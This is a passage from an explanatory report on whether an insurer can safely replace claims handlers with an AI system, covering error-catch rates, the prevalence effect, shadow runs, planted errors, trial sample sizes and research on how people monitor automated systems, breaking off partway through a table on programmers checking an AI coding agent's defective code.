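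One tree deals with an operator who leaves the control room. Assessors estimate how long he might be away and whether that is longer than the shortest time in which the situation could become unrecoverable. They also consider what would happen if he fell or was delayed, how he would learn of an alarm, how reliable the pager or siren is, and whether there is a backup. The arrangement fails if nothing would alert him, or if he could be away too long and the company can't give a sufficient and robust justification. Assessors must support their answers with evidence such as alarm records, timed exercises and data from past incidents.

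The assessors also rate the plant on about a dozen "ladders", each of which describes practice from poor to excellent in an area such as training, fatigue or teamwork. A line across each ladder separates acceptable practice from unacceptable. On the lowest rung for training, new operators simply learn from their colleagues, as the insurer's new handlers do from Tom.

A company planning a job cut assesses its present arrangements, then the proposed ones, and changes the plan until the proposed arrangements score at least as well as the present ones. It repeats the assessment within six months of the cut. A company that fails the assessment doesn't always need to hire, because it may be able to move tasks, rewrite procedures or improve its equipment.

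Some mistakes in a claims office become irreversible at a known time. Suppose an insurer's payments go out at 4 pm and can't be recalled. Each handler works seven hours a day, and a storm brings 600 claims at once. Handlers now spend half an hour on each claim. Under the plan, the AI system decides 480 of the claims, and people spend 45 minutes on each of the remaining 120, which are harder.

| Scenario and question | Twelve people, no AI | Six people with AI |
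|---|---|---|
| A storm brings 600 claims. How long until all have a decision? | 300 hours of work, or 3.6 days | 90 hours of work, or 2.1 days: better than now |
| At noon, a software fault stops the deduction of the £250 that each customer should pay. Would anyone notice before 4 pm? | Yes; Tom looks at the totals at 3 pm | No; nobody looks until the next morning: fail |
| Someone does notice, at 2 pm. Can anyone stop the payments by 4 pm? | Yes; Tom is at his desk | Perhaps not; only the manager can, and she may be out of reach for three hours: fail |

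The smaller team copes better with the storm because the AI system does so much of the work. But it fails the other two tests, and those failures are most expensive on the day of the storm. If the fault affects all 480 claims that the AI system decides, the insurer overpays £120,000 by 4 pm. The team could detect the fault if an automatic warning went to a named person whenever the average payment jumped. It could stop the overpayments if the insurer held payments overnight or gave a second person the authority to stop them. The insurer might then pass with six people, if one of them knows what Tom knows.

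Brabazon and Conlin reviewed research in nuclear power plant simulators, which also gives no simple rule for crew size. Larger crews were more effective with conventional displays because the extra person helped gather information, but an extra person made little difference with advanced displays that combined the information. Yet the computerised systems increased workload, especially for small crews, although vendors had assumed the systems would reduce it.

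HSE's *Human factors* pages call the method essential guidance for judging staffing before and after a change, and the Energy Institute's *Safe Staffing Arrangements* (2004) extends it to automated plants. Brabazon and Conlin describe it as robust and resistant to manipulation. They based that judgment on partial trials at two companies and comments from people who tried the method, not on a comparison of accident rates. This is better evidence that the method is practical than that it prevents accidents.

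### Workers who have reason to exaggerate

People who fear for their jobs have a reason to make their hidden work sound important. Brabazon and Conlin thought that operators' self-assessment questionnaires could also be biased, because a culture of blame affects what people are willing to write down. An insurer that only asked its claims handlers how many errors they catch would have little reason to trust their answers.

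The critical decision method makes it harder for people to exaggerate. As Global Cognition explains, the interviewer asks people about the toughest challenges they have faced instead of asking them to rate their own skills. Ines has to name a specific claim where she spotted fraud, and the insurer can then look up the invoice, listen to the call and separately ask a colleague what happened. The insurer can also interview people who have retired or moved to other departments, since they have less to gain from exaggerating. Ines could still choose her most flattering case, so the interview can establish that she catches such errors but not how often.

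Workers may also play down what they do because some of it breaks the rules. At Texas City, staff broke the rules by filling the tower too high, and some feared retaliation for reporting safety problems. Suchman also warned that making work visible can help managers control it, which gives the handlers another reason to hold back. The insurer will probably learn more if it first promises that nobody will lose a job because of what they reveal.

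Managers have their own reasons to believe that a smaller team will cope, especially if they have already promised the savings. At Texas City, the union complained about staffing in 2000, and an experienced supervisor warned in November 2004 that running the three units safely required two control-room operators. The CSB later agreed that the startup had needed more people, although the complaint and the warning could both have seemed self-interested. It also checked a suspicion that telephone calls had distracted the operator, and rejected it. Telephone records listed 15 calls in the critical period, 11 of them shorter than a minute.

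## Measuring how many errors people catch, and testing a cut before it is final

The insurer's search showed that Ines stops bad invoices and that handlers correct each other's totals, but not how often. To compare the present team with the AI system, the insurer needs to know how often a claim goes wrong and how many of those errors somebody catches. The formula for escaped errors works with rates as well as counts:

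escaped-error rate = error rate × (1 − catch rate).

Suppose claims handlers make a mistake in 5 percent of claims and their colleagues catch 80 percent of those mistakes. Then 1 percent of claims go out wrong (5% × 0.2). If an AI system replaces them all and makes a mistake in only 2 percent of claims, nobody is left to catch its mistakes, so twice as many wrong claims reach customers even though the AI is more accurate than the handlers were.

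To match the old result, somebody would have to catch half of the AI's errors, since 2% × (1 − 0.5) = 1%. For other numbers,

catch rate needed = 1 − (old escaped-error rate ÷ AI's error rate).

If an AI erred in 4 percent of claims, people would need to catch 75 percent of its errors to match the old team. An AI that erred in less than 1 percent would beat the old team without any checking, and some current systems may be that good at routine work. In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, drafted 140 briefs with figures from companies' financial filings, and an automatic audit found no errors.

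### When checkers miss the same errors

Many organisations check work more than once. If the checks are independent, the insurer can multiply the shares of errors that each one misses. With a 5 percent error rate before checking and two colleagues who each catch 80 percent of errors, the escaped-error rate is 5% × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.2 percent.

This assumes that the second colleague catches errors the first one missed at the same rate as any other errors. Suppose there are 100 errors, of which 80 are sums that don't add up and 20 are plausible invoices for work that no builder did. Both colleagues spot every bad sum but none of the false invoices. Each catches 80 percent of the errors, so multiplying their miss rates gives an estimate of 4 missed errors. The actual number is 20, because the second colleague catches nothing that the first one missed.

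Most pairs of checkers probably fall between these extremes. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes an experiment in which people searched the same displays twice. In some displays, they missed the same target both times in 12.8 percent of cases, compared with the 6.8 percent expected if the misses were independent. In others, double misses were no more common than chance predicts. Each person was compared only with themselves, but two colleagues with the same training may well share blind spots, and so may AI systems. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), all the AI systems tested on 100 planted errors missed the same seven.

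The insurer can avoid the problem by measuring the second colleague's rate only on claims that the first has already passed. That rate reflects any blind spots the two share, so the insurer can safely multiply by it.

### What pharmacists and nurses catch

A 2006 study by Cina, Gandhi and colleagues, summarised by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality in *Hospital pharmacy medication dispensing is highly accurate, but still inadequate*, measured a catch rate this way in a hospital pharmacy. Observers watched the pharmacy fill 140,755 doses over seven months and found errors in 5,075 of them, or 3.6 percent. Pharmacists caught 4,016 of these during their routine check, a catch rate of 79 percent. The other 1,059, or 0.75 percent of all doses, would have left the pharmacy.

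The pharmacy couldn't have measured its catch rate without observers, because its staff didn't know how many errors they had missed. The 79 percent figure would be too high if the observers also overlooked some errors, or if the pharmacists took more care because someone was watching.

Nurses check next and catch only about a third of the dispensing errors that leave the pharmacy. If that held at this hospital, errors would reach patients in about 0.5 percent of doses (0.75% × 2/3). The nurses' lower catch rate doesn't mean they are less careful than pharmacists, who have probably already removed the easier errors. These rates may no longer hold, because many hospitals have since introduced bar-code scanning, which substantially reduces dispensing errors.

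Most of the escaped errors were harmless. According to AHRQ, 249 of the 1,059 could have injured a patient, including 70 that were serious and 2 that were life-threatening. A panel of physicians rated 26 errors as potentially life-threatening. If the 26 include errors that pharmacists caught, then pharmacists stopped 24 of them, or 92 percent, and counting every error equally would undervalue their work.

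### Weighting errors by harm

The insurer can allow for this by calculating the expected cost of each kind of error and adding up the results:

expected cost = error rate × (1 − catch rate) × cost of one escaped error.

Suppose the present team lets 10 errors through in every 1,000 claims, and each costs £40 to put right, for a total of £400. An AI system whose reviewers catch half of its errors also lets 10 through. Nine of them cost £40 each, but the other is a forged invoice that costs £4,000. The total is £4,360, nearly eleven times as much for the same number of missed errors.

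AI errors vary widely in severity. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI compared its models' work with that of professionals in many occupations. Where GPT-5 did worse than the professional, graders most often called its work acceptable but weaker. They rated about 3 percent of these failures as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. Newer models will have different rates, but an average would still hide the few most serious failures.

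If nobody knows what an escaped error costs, Lijo suggests calculating the cost at which the decision would change. The insurer's AI system saves about 26 minutes of a handler's time on each claim it decides. At £20 an hour, that is £875 per 100 claims. Without checking, one extra error escapes per 100 claims, so the cut saves money only if an escaped error costs less than £875 on average. Customers would get a worse service whether or not it saves money.

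Lijo applies the same calculation to an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants GPT-4, a 2023 model, for a task chosen because the model handled it badly. Consultants who also received an overview of prompt writing finished 11.5 minutes sooner than those without AI, but only 60 percent of them got the right answer, compared with 84.5 percent of those without AI. The time saved was worth it only if correcting a wrong answer later took less than about 47 minutes.

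### Rare errors are easier to miss

The insurer might keep some colleagues to check the AI's decisions. If they still caught 80 percent of errors, only 0.4 percent of claims would go out with errors. But they would now be looking for 2 errors in every 100 claims instead of 5, and people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Their volunteers searched images somewhat like those on an airport baggage scanner. They missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. After saying "nothing there" many times in a row, people gave up each search sooner.

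In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many of these people had seen the target but pressed the wrong key out of habit. They repeated the experiment with 20 young adults looking for tools among other objects, and let half of them correct their previous answer.

| Images containing a target | Targets missed, no corrections allowed | Targets missed, corrections allowed |
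|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

With corrections allowed, the differences were no longer statistically significant. An "undo" button may therefore help people who make a decision every few seconds. It should help the insurer less, because a handler who spends several minutes on a claim is unlikely to approve it by reflex.

The effect can also appear in slower, expert work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers into the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service, where about 1 percent of scans then showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the 50. Six of them later read the same 50 in a session where half of the scans showed cancer, and missed 12 percent. They knew the later session was a study, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

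Targets can be much rarer than that. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 percent of items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

Other studies disagree about when the effect occurs. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, perhaps because its task was easy. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to drifting attention, which is a problem for anyone who watches a machine for long. All these experiments used images, so applying them to insurance claims is an extrapolation.

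Making fewer errors still helps, despite the prevalence effect. In Wolfe's experiment, volunteers missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. They therefore missed a target in 3.5 percent of all images when targets were common, but in only 0.3 percent when they were rare.

### The example with a falling catch rate

Checkers may also have a sensible reason to check less as the AI improves. Lijo models a worker who balances the time spent checking against the time lost to an escaped error. In one example, it takes 5 minutes on average to find an error and 10 to repair it, and an escaped error wastes 600 minutes. When 5 percent of the work is wrong, this worker checks for about 9 minutes and catches 83 percent of errors. At 2 percent, the worker checks for about 4 minutes and catches 58 percent. The escaped-error rate is 0.85 percent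 in both cases, so the better AI makes the work faster but no more accurate. The exact results depend on Lijo's assumptions about how people find errors.

Doctors who read AI drafts have done worse than that. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* summarises an experiment by Biro and colleagues, who gave 20 primary-care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. On average the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. The main reason may be trust, since 90 percent of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy. It can't be that errors were rare, because more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. The experiment was small and no real patient depended on the answers.

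The table below applies these catch rates to an AI that errs in 2 percent of claims. The old team let through 1 percent.

| Who checks the AI's decisions | Catch rate | Claims that go out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues who are as good as before | 80% | 0.4% |
| People who miss as much as the volunteers of Fleck and Mitroff at 2% prevalence, with no corrections | 69% | 0.6% |
| The worker in Lijo's model | 58% | 0.85% |
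| Checkers who just match the old result | 50% | 1.0% |
| People who miss as much as the doctors in the PcMED Project summary | 33% | 1.3% |
| Nobody | 0% | 2.0% |

The prevalence effect alone would probably leave the insurer better off than before. A team that trusted the AI as much as those doctors did would leave the insurer worse off. The insurer can't tell from published studies which outcome to expect, so it has to test its own staff.

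### Shadow running

Shadow running means letting the AI handle real cases while people still do the work, and comparing the results. For a month, the insurer's AI system decides every claim of up to £5,000, but its decisions go into a file instead of to customers, and the handlers can't see them. An experienced assessor then examines every claim where the AI and the handlers disagree, without knowing which decision is the AI's. The assessor also examines a random sample of the claims where they agree, because both can be wrong.

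A Swedish breast-screening trial called ScreenTrustCAD did something close to this. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the AI read each scan alongside two radiologists, who didn't see its results. The trial wasn't a pure shadow run, because a high AI risk score sent a scan to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it, but the researchers could still compare different combinations of readers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist with the AI found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists did, and the AI alone found 2 percent fewer. Both results counted as no worse than the usual pair's, within the margin the trial allowed.

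A shadow run can overstate how well the AI performs, because the people whose work it might replace are still working. If Tom corrects an old policy record in the morning and the AI reads it in the afternoon, the AI gets credit for a correct answer that depended on Tom. The insurer should therefore give the AI each file as it first arrived, without any handler's changes.

### Planted errors

The shadow run measures how often the AI is wrong. To learn how many errors people catch, the insurer can plant errors for which it knows the right answers. Evans and colleagues made up names, dates of birth and identification numbers for their 50 cancer scans and 50 normal ones, and added the scans to the radiologists' work over nine months. They blocked official results for the invented patients. None of the 14 radiologists reported recognising a planted case.

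The insurer could add three faulty claims each working day for four weeks and block payment on them. If handlers caught 48 of the 60, their catch rate would be 80 percent, give or take 10 points. The errors should resemble those that the earlier search found, including missing information as well as wrong entries. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) notes that doctors in the experiment with AI-drafted messages caught only a quarter to a third of either kind. The handlers should know that planted claims exist and that the insurer won't use the results to choose who leaves.

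Airports already test screeners this way. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that projects pictures of weapons into X-ray images of travellers' bags. The system tells screeners at once when they have found a fake, and those who do badly over a month need more training.

Planting errors can also make people better at finding them. Becker and colleagues scattered 50 planted targets among 250 ordinary searches, and people then found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. But the benefit depended on how often the same kind of target had been planted. If an insurer plants only wrong totals, its handlers may get better at spotting those but not forged invoices. The catch rate it measures would then be too high for the errors it didn't plant.

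Planting errors may not replace a second checker either. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that readers did not detect more cancers with planting than when two people read each scan.

### How many claims the test needs

If the insurer wants to show with 95 percent confidence that the AI makes serious errors in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 claims, it needs about 3,000 claims with no serious error. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no serious error in 3,000 claims would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 percent. A higher rate would make that chance even smaller. At this confidence level, the number of error-free claims needed is roughly 3 divided by the error rate to be ruled out.

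Each failure raises the number of claims needed:

| Rate to rule out | Claims needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,500 | 63,000 |

Twelve handlers who spend half an hour on each claim settle 168 a day. If about 134 of those are small enough for the AI, it takes 22 working days to settle 3,000 of these smaller claims. Lijo's 140 perfect briefs are only enough evidence for an error rate below 2.1 percent, so they couldn't rule out the 2 percent error rate in the insurer's example.

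These numbers assume that the assessor finds every failure. If the assessor catches only 80 percent, a clean run of 3,000 is evidence for a failure rate below about 1 in 800. If the assessor catches errors only as often as the doctors did, the same run is evidence for a rate below only 1 in 330. The insurer should therefore plant errors in the assessor's pile too.

The test claims must also resemble future ones. If the insurer finds no errors in June, it still doesn't know how well the AI will handle claims for frozen pipes, and it must count errors again for each new version of the AI. Checking 3,000 separate claims also can't show how likely a software fault is to spoil a whole day's payments at once.

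### Withdrawing some of the people

The insurer can next try the smaller team on part of the work, with a comparison group. Another Swedish breast-screening trial, MASAI, randomly assigned 105,915 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, two radiologists read the scans that the AI rated as high risk, and one read the rest.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that this reduced the reading work by 44 percent. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group. The errors that screening misses are mostly cancers that appear after a clear result and before the next scan. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that these were 12 percent less common in the AI group, a difference small enough to be chance. The trial is strong evidence that a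 service can sometimes remove a large share of human checking without letting more errors through. But a radiologist still read every scan, so the trial doesn't show that the AI could work alone.

The insurer could send a random half of the smaller claims to the AI and six handlers, and the other half to the remaining six, who would work as before. The two groups shouldn't share an office. If Tom sits within earshot of both, he will keep answering questions and spotting odd totals for the group that is supposed to manage without him, and the test won't show what the insurer loses without him. The insurer should also record any call from the AI group to Tom.

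An assessor who doesn't know which group handled a claim then checks the results. The insurer needs about 2,300 claims in each group, which takes about seven weeks, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between escaped-error rates of 1 percent and 2 percent. At 15 minutes a claim and £20 an hour, checking all 4,600 costs £23,000, compared with the £180,000 a year the cut would save in wages. Detecting a smaller difference, between 1 percent and 1.2 percent, would take about 43,000 claims in each group, which is more than a company this small can test.

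### Deciding when to stop, and keeping a way back

Before the trial, the insurer should write down which results would end it. Otherwise a manager who has promised the savings can explain away each bad result. The insurer might stop the trial at once if a single error costs more than £10,000, or if the assessor finds ten or more errors in the AI group's first 500 claims. If the AI group were as good as the old team, it would let through about five errors in those claims, and ten or more would happen by chance only 3 percent of the time. If its true error rate were 2 percent, this rule would stop the trial a little over half the time, so the insurer needs later checks as well. It should fix their dates in advance, because checking every day would make a false alarm much more likely.

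The insurer shouldn't rely on complaints to decide when to stop, because they arrive weeks late and customers who are overpaid may never complain.

A decision to stop is useful only if the old arrangement still exists. Commonwealth Bank could cancel its cuts cheaply because most or all of the staff were still there. The insurer can keep its twelve handlers, their access to the claims system and their authority to stop payments until the trial ends. It can also practise switching back for a day. Keeping six people for three extra months costs £45,000 in wages. That is a lot to pay if the AI turns out to be fine, but those people are also settling claims and serving as the comparison group. If winter claims are the hardest, the insurer should keep the old arrangement available through a winter.

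### How much time checking takes

Keeping people to check the AI reduces the savings. In a Robert Half survey of 1,005 workers, reported by HRD, Canadian workers said they spend a third of their task time checking and refining AI output. This is at best a rough guide to the reduction, because it is the workers' own estimate and includes time spent improving work that was already correct. It also doesn't show how long they used to spend checking work they had done themselves.

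*GDPval* has better evidence, because software recorded how long experts took to assess the AI's work. They took 109 minutes on average, 27 percent of the 404 minutes a professional took to do the task. GPT-5 produced its versions about 90 times faster than the professionals, but once an expert had checked each one and redone those that weren't better than a professional's, the process was only 1.12 times faster than working without AI.

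Work from newer models needs less redoing, but it isn't necessarily quicker to check. If 80 percent of the AI's versions were good enough, the same calculation would give a process 2.1 times faster. Lijo points out that even a perfect model could make the process only about 3.6 times faster if somebody still spent 109 minutes checking every result. But *GDPval* leaves out the time companies already spend reviewing people's work, which makes AI look worse by comparison.

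Savings can be small when the original task is short. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per message, which reviewing the drafts may offset. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined computer logs for 75 health professionals in New York and found that they used only 19.4 percent of the drafts. The system also wrote drafts for the 80 percent of messages that got no reply, which gave staff more to read for no benefit.

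If checking an insurance claim also takes 27 percent as long as deciding it, a handler needs about 8 minutes to check each one. In the storm that brings 600 claims at once, checking all 480 of the AI's decisions would add 65 hours to the 90 already planned. Six people would then clear the backlog in 3.7 days, compared with 2.1 days without checking and 3.6 days for the present team of twelve. So the insurer could check every AI decision with half the staff and serve customers about as quickly as it does now.

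Whether it should do so depends on the kind of error. Checking 100 claims costs about £270. If 2 percent are wrong and the handler catches half, each error caught costs £270, which is well worth paying to stop a £4,000 forgery but not a £40 mistake. Tom's check of the day's totals takes five minutes and costs less than £2. It would miss an individual forged invoice, but it would stop the software fault that overpaid 480 customers by £250 each.

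## Setting people to monitor an automated system

Tom's check of the day's totals takes five minutes, but somebody has to do it properly every working day for years. During a trial, everyone knows that the insurer is looking for errors. Two years later, the AI system may have run for months without a serious fault, and the person monitoring it will have other work to do.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known account of why people monitor automated systems badly. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, such as chemical works and power stations, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to the one expected. Engineers automated plants partly to get rid of problems with human operators, and she argued that automation could make those problems larger.

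### The tasks that remain

Bainbridge began with designers who see the operator as unreliable and inefficient and try to remove the operator from the system. Designers make errors too, and she thought these could be a major source of operating problems, though she admitted that people who had collected figures were reluctant to publish them. Designers also leave the operator with every task that nobody could work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of duties with little support for doing them.

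The insurer's plan has this flaw. On the day of the storm, the AI system decides 480 of the 600 claims. The six remaining handlers decide the 120 hardest claims, take calls from unhappy customers, and have to notice if something goes wrong with the other 480. The insurer deliberately chose only the first of these duties for them, and the other two were left over.

An operator who notices a fault must either call someone more experienced or take over. Taking over can be harder than the old manual job. Bainbridge cites studies, collected by Edwards and Lees in 1974, of operators changing a plant's output level. Experienced operators made few adjustments, and the output moved smoothly to the new level. With inexperienced operators, the output swung around the target. Someone who has only watched for years may have lost this skill and control the plant like a beginner, at a time when it is already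 behaving abnormally. They then can't easily tell whether a swing comes from the fault or from their own last correction.

She also thought monitoring was a miserable job because it was very boring but carried a lot of responsibility. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

### Attention to a quiet display

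Bainbridge's most quoted claim is that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the display. She cited experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950, and concluded that watching for unlikely abnormalities is "humanly impossible" and that an automatic alarm has to do it.

"Impossible" is probably too strong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on people and AI, describes later vigilance studies as showing that monitoring gets worse the longer it lasts. But a monitor who misses more faults after half an hour still catches some. That may be good enough for refunds, but it is little reassurance at a plant where one missed fault can kill people.

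Managers used to keep operators alert by making them write down the readings at intervals. Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Tom's successor could tick a box marked "totals checked" every afternoon in the same way. A long run of good performance makes matters worse, since she expected operators to stop monitoring effectively once a system had worked acceptably for a long time. (Rare errors are also easier to miss when people do look, as the experiments on the prevalence effect found.)

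People who supervise AI agents often have the opposite problem of too much to check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, in which users must approve so many actions in a row that they stop paying close attention. Meanwhile, the agent produces plans, explanations and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them. If the insurer required a handler to click "approve" on each of the 480 claims, the handler's work would still be monotonous.

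### The running picture

Someone who controls a process by hand knows more than the current readings. They also know what they did ten minutes ago, what they expect to happen next and what they plan to do about it. Bainbridge called this working storage, and it takes time to build. Operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone monitoring an automated system who suddenly has to act hasn't had that time and must decide on very little information.

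A handler who has spent the morning on storm claims knows which streets flooded and which roofer has doubled his prices. A handler who has spent it on other work knows neither. Whether this matters depends on how fast the harm arrives. A human monitor can prevent it only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is done.

If Tom looks at the totals at 3 pm and needs 20 minutes to work out what is wrong and 10 minutes to stop the payments, he finishes half an hour before they go out at 4 pm. If the insurer switched to instant payments, he would see the totals only after the money had gone, so making him more attentive would hardly help.

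Automation can also shorten the time available to respond by hiding the early signs of a failure. For example, a controller might keep a tank at 80°C by adjusting a steam valve. As the pipe slowly clogs, the controller opens the valve wider and the temperature stays at 80°C. An operator turning the valve by hand would have wondered why it had to keep being opened further. Someone watching the thermometer sees a normal reading until the valve is fully open, when the controller can no longer compensate and the temperature starts to fall. Bainbridge described this as automatic control camouflaging a failure, and recommended that the automatic system also monitor for unusual movement in whatever it is adjusting.

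### Checking a machine that decides better

Bainbridge thought monitoring had a more serious problem than boredom. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it works. If someone can specify a decision fully, a computer can make it faster, weigh more factors and apply the criteria more exactly than a person can, so nobody can check in real time that the computer is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the company bought the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, it's unclear why that judgment should settle the matter.

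Some evidence suggests that such checking can do harm. Bainbridge mentions a study Ephrath reported in 1980, in which performance was worse with a computer's help because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. Margondai and colleagues cite a much larger 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and others, which pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations overall and by 0.54 where the AI was better. Where the person was better, the combination beat the person alone by 0.46. Most of these experiments used simple systems that predate today's language models, and their results varied enormously.

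But the argument is weaker than it looks, because checking a decision can be much easier than making it. Tom couldn't decide 480 claims in five minutes, but he can see that the total is £120,000 too high. A checker may also know something that the AI doesn't. Ines doubted the plumber's invoice because of a remark on the phone, and she would have been right to stop that payment even if the AI were better than her at judging invoices. Bainbridge's argument only rules out asking a person to go over the machine's whole decision, using the same information, at the machine's speed.

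She did see one way to make detailed checking possible. The computer could make decisions using methods and a pace that the operator can follow, even when other methods would be more technically efficient. A company that does this gives up some of the speed it paid for.

### Complacency

Researchers call it complacency when people monitor an automated system too little because it usually works. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for people's attention. If the insurer also gives the monitor difficult claims to handle, the claims will take attention away from the system. Giving the monitor no other work doesn't solve this, because attention fades when people only monitor.

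Better automation can make people less careful. Margondai and colleagues describe a field experiment in which recruiters using a high-quality AI reviewed résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters using a deliberately imperfect one. In another experiment, radiologists reading mammograms were right about 80 percent of the time, but only 20 to 45 percent when a system they believed was an AI gave a wrong suggestion. Experience reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

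The usual summary of this research is the "lumberjack effect", from the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. More automation gives better results while it works and worse ones when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues tested this idea in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments and later defended it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. (DOA, or degree of automation, is how much of a task the machine does and how independently.) In the meta-analysis, 12 of the 16 experiments with data on normal operation found better performance with more automation. Nine experiments tested how well people did the task by hand after the automation failed, and in five of those, people did worse when the task had been more automated. Performance suffered most where the machine had moved from analysing information to choosing the action.

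### Objections to the pessimistic view

The most obvious objection is that automation often makes the whole system safer even if the people in it become worse monitors. Suppose a plant under manual control has ten dangerous faults a year, and its operators recover from 90 percent of them, leaving one accident. Automation reduces the faults to two a year, but the operators, now bored, recover from only 60 percent, leaving 0.8 accidents a year. The plant would become more dangerous only if their recovery rate fell below 50 percent. Someone who measured only that rate would still find a serious decline.

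Realistic tests have also produced results that don't fit the lumberjack effect. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, studied a complex control environment and found that people reported less workload as automation increased, during both normal running and disruptions. Performance varied least from person to person at the highest level of automation. Balfe et al. nevertheless thought a middle level might bring much of the benefit for less money.

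In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had expert operators test a nuclear plant's pressure-relief system in a full-scale simulator. The operators worked either by hand or with increasing help from a computer that guided them through the procedure. According to Wickens and colleagues, more automation didn't make the operators worse at handling a failure, and their measured awareness of the situation improved.

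Wickens and colleagues replied that a valve in the plant had failed while the computer went on working, so it would hardly be surprising if a reliable assistant helped people deal with the fault. They also pointed out that the experiment did not measure routine performance, and that its awareness test covered whether operators knew which readings were important, not what the readings were. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment might have missed a real difference. The operators' ratings did fit the lumberjack effect. But Wickens and colleagues conceded that their meta-analysis had lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and they called the question open. In a reply to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that anyone can predict performance in such settings from experiments like these.

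The reply about the valve seems right to me as a matter of logic, and it is useful to anyone planning a job cut.

An AI that helps handlers deal with a storm may well make them better at it, but it leaves them less able to cope when the AI itself fails.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) raise another objection in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, which rereads Bainbridge four decades on. They accept her ironies, but argue that the blame lies with an earlier mistake, when engineers treat people as unreliable machine parts. Engineers then assume that a machine can replace a person without changing anything else, which holds only if the parts of the system don't affect each other. Hollnagel and Dekker think most systems work because people can vary what they do. In one of their examples, new equipment in an operating theatre didn't show anaesthetists the rapid changes in blood pressure that they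 needed to see. The staff worked out an elaborate way of setting up the display before every operation, and came to call the result the "normal" screen.

On this view, a monitor who misses a fault is usually a sign of a badly designed job. Hollnagel and Dekker point to the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in which software that nobody had told the pilots about pushed the aircraft's nose down. The pilots could not have learned about the software by paying closer attention. Hollnagel and Dekker argue from examples and don't measure how often improvisation helps. Improvisation can also do harm, as it did at Texas City, where operators had improvised a habit of overfilling the tower.

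### What 36 programmers missed

Most of this evidence comes from plants, cockpits and older software. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) tested people supervising an AI coding agent. The 36 participants were 19 to 35 years old and could all program in Python, most at an intermediate level. Each completed six short tasks in two rounds of three. The agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. The code had to pass an automatic test before they could hand it over, and the instructions warned that this test covered only basic functions.

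In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task. In another, it had a defect that made the automatic test fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the third, it had a silent defect, which the test didn't reveal. One program with a silent defect added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again wouldn't reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. But entering a charge of 20 and a refund of 20 would have produced a balance of 20 instead of zero.

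The researchers had usable results for 71 tasks with a silent defect, and traced how far the participant got in each.

| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) | Both rounds (71 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required test | 33 | 32 | 65 |
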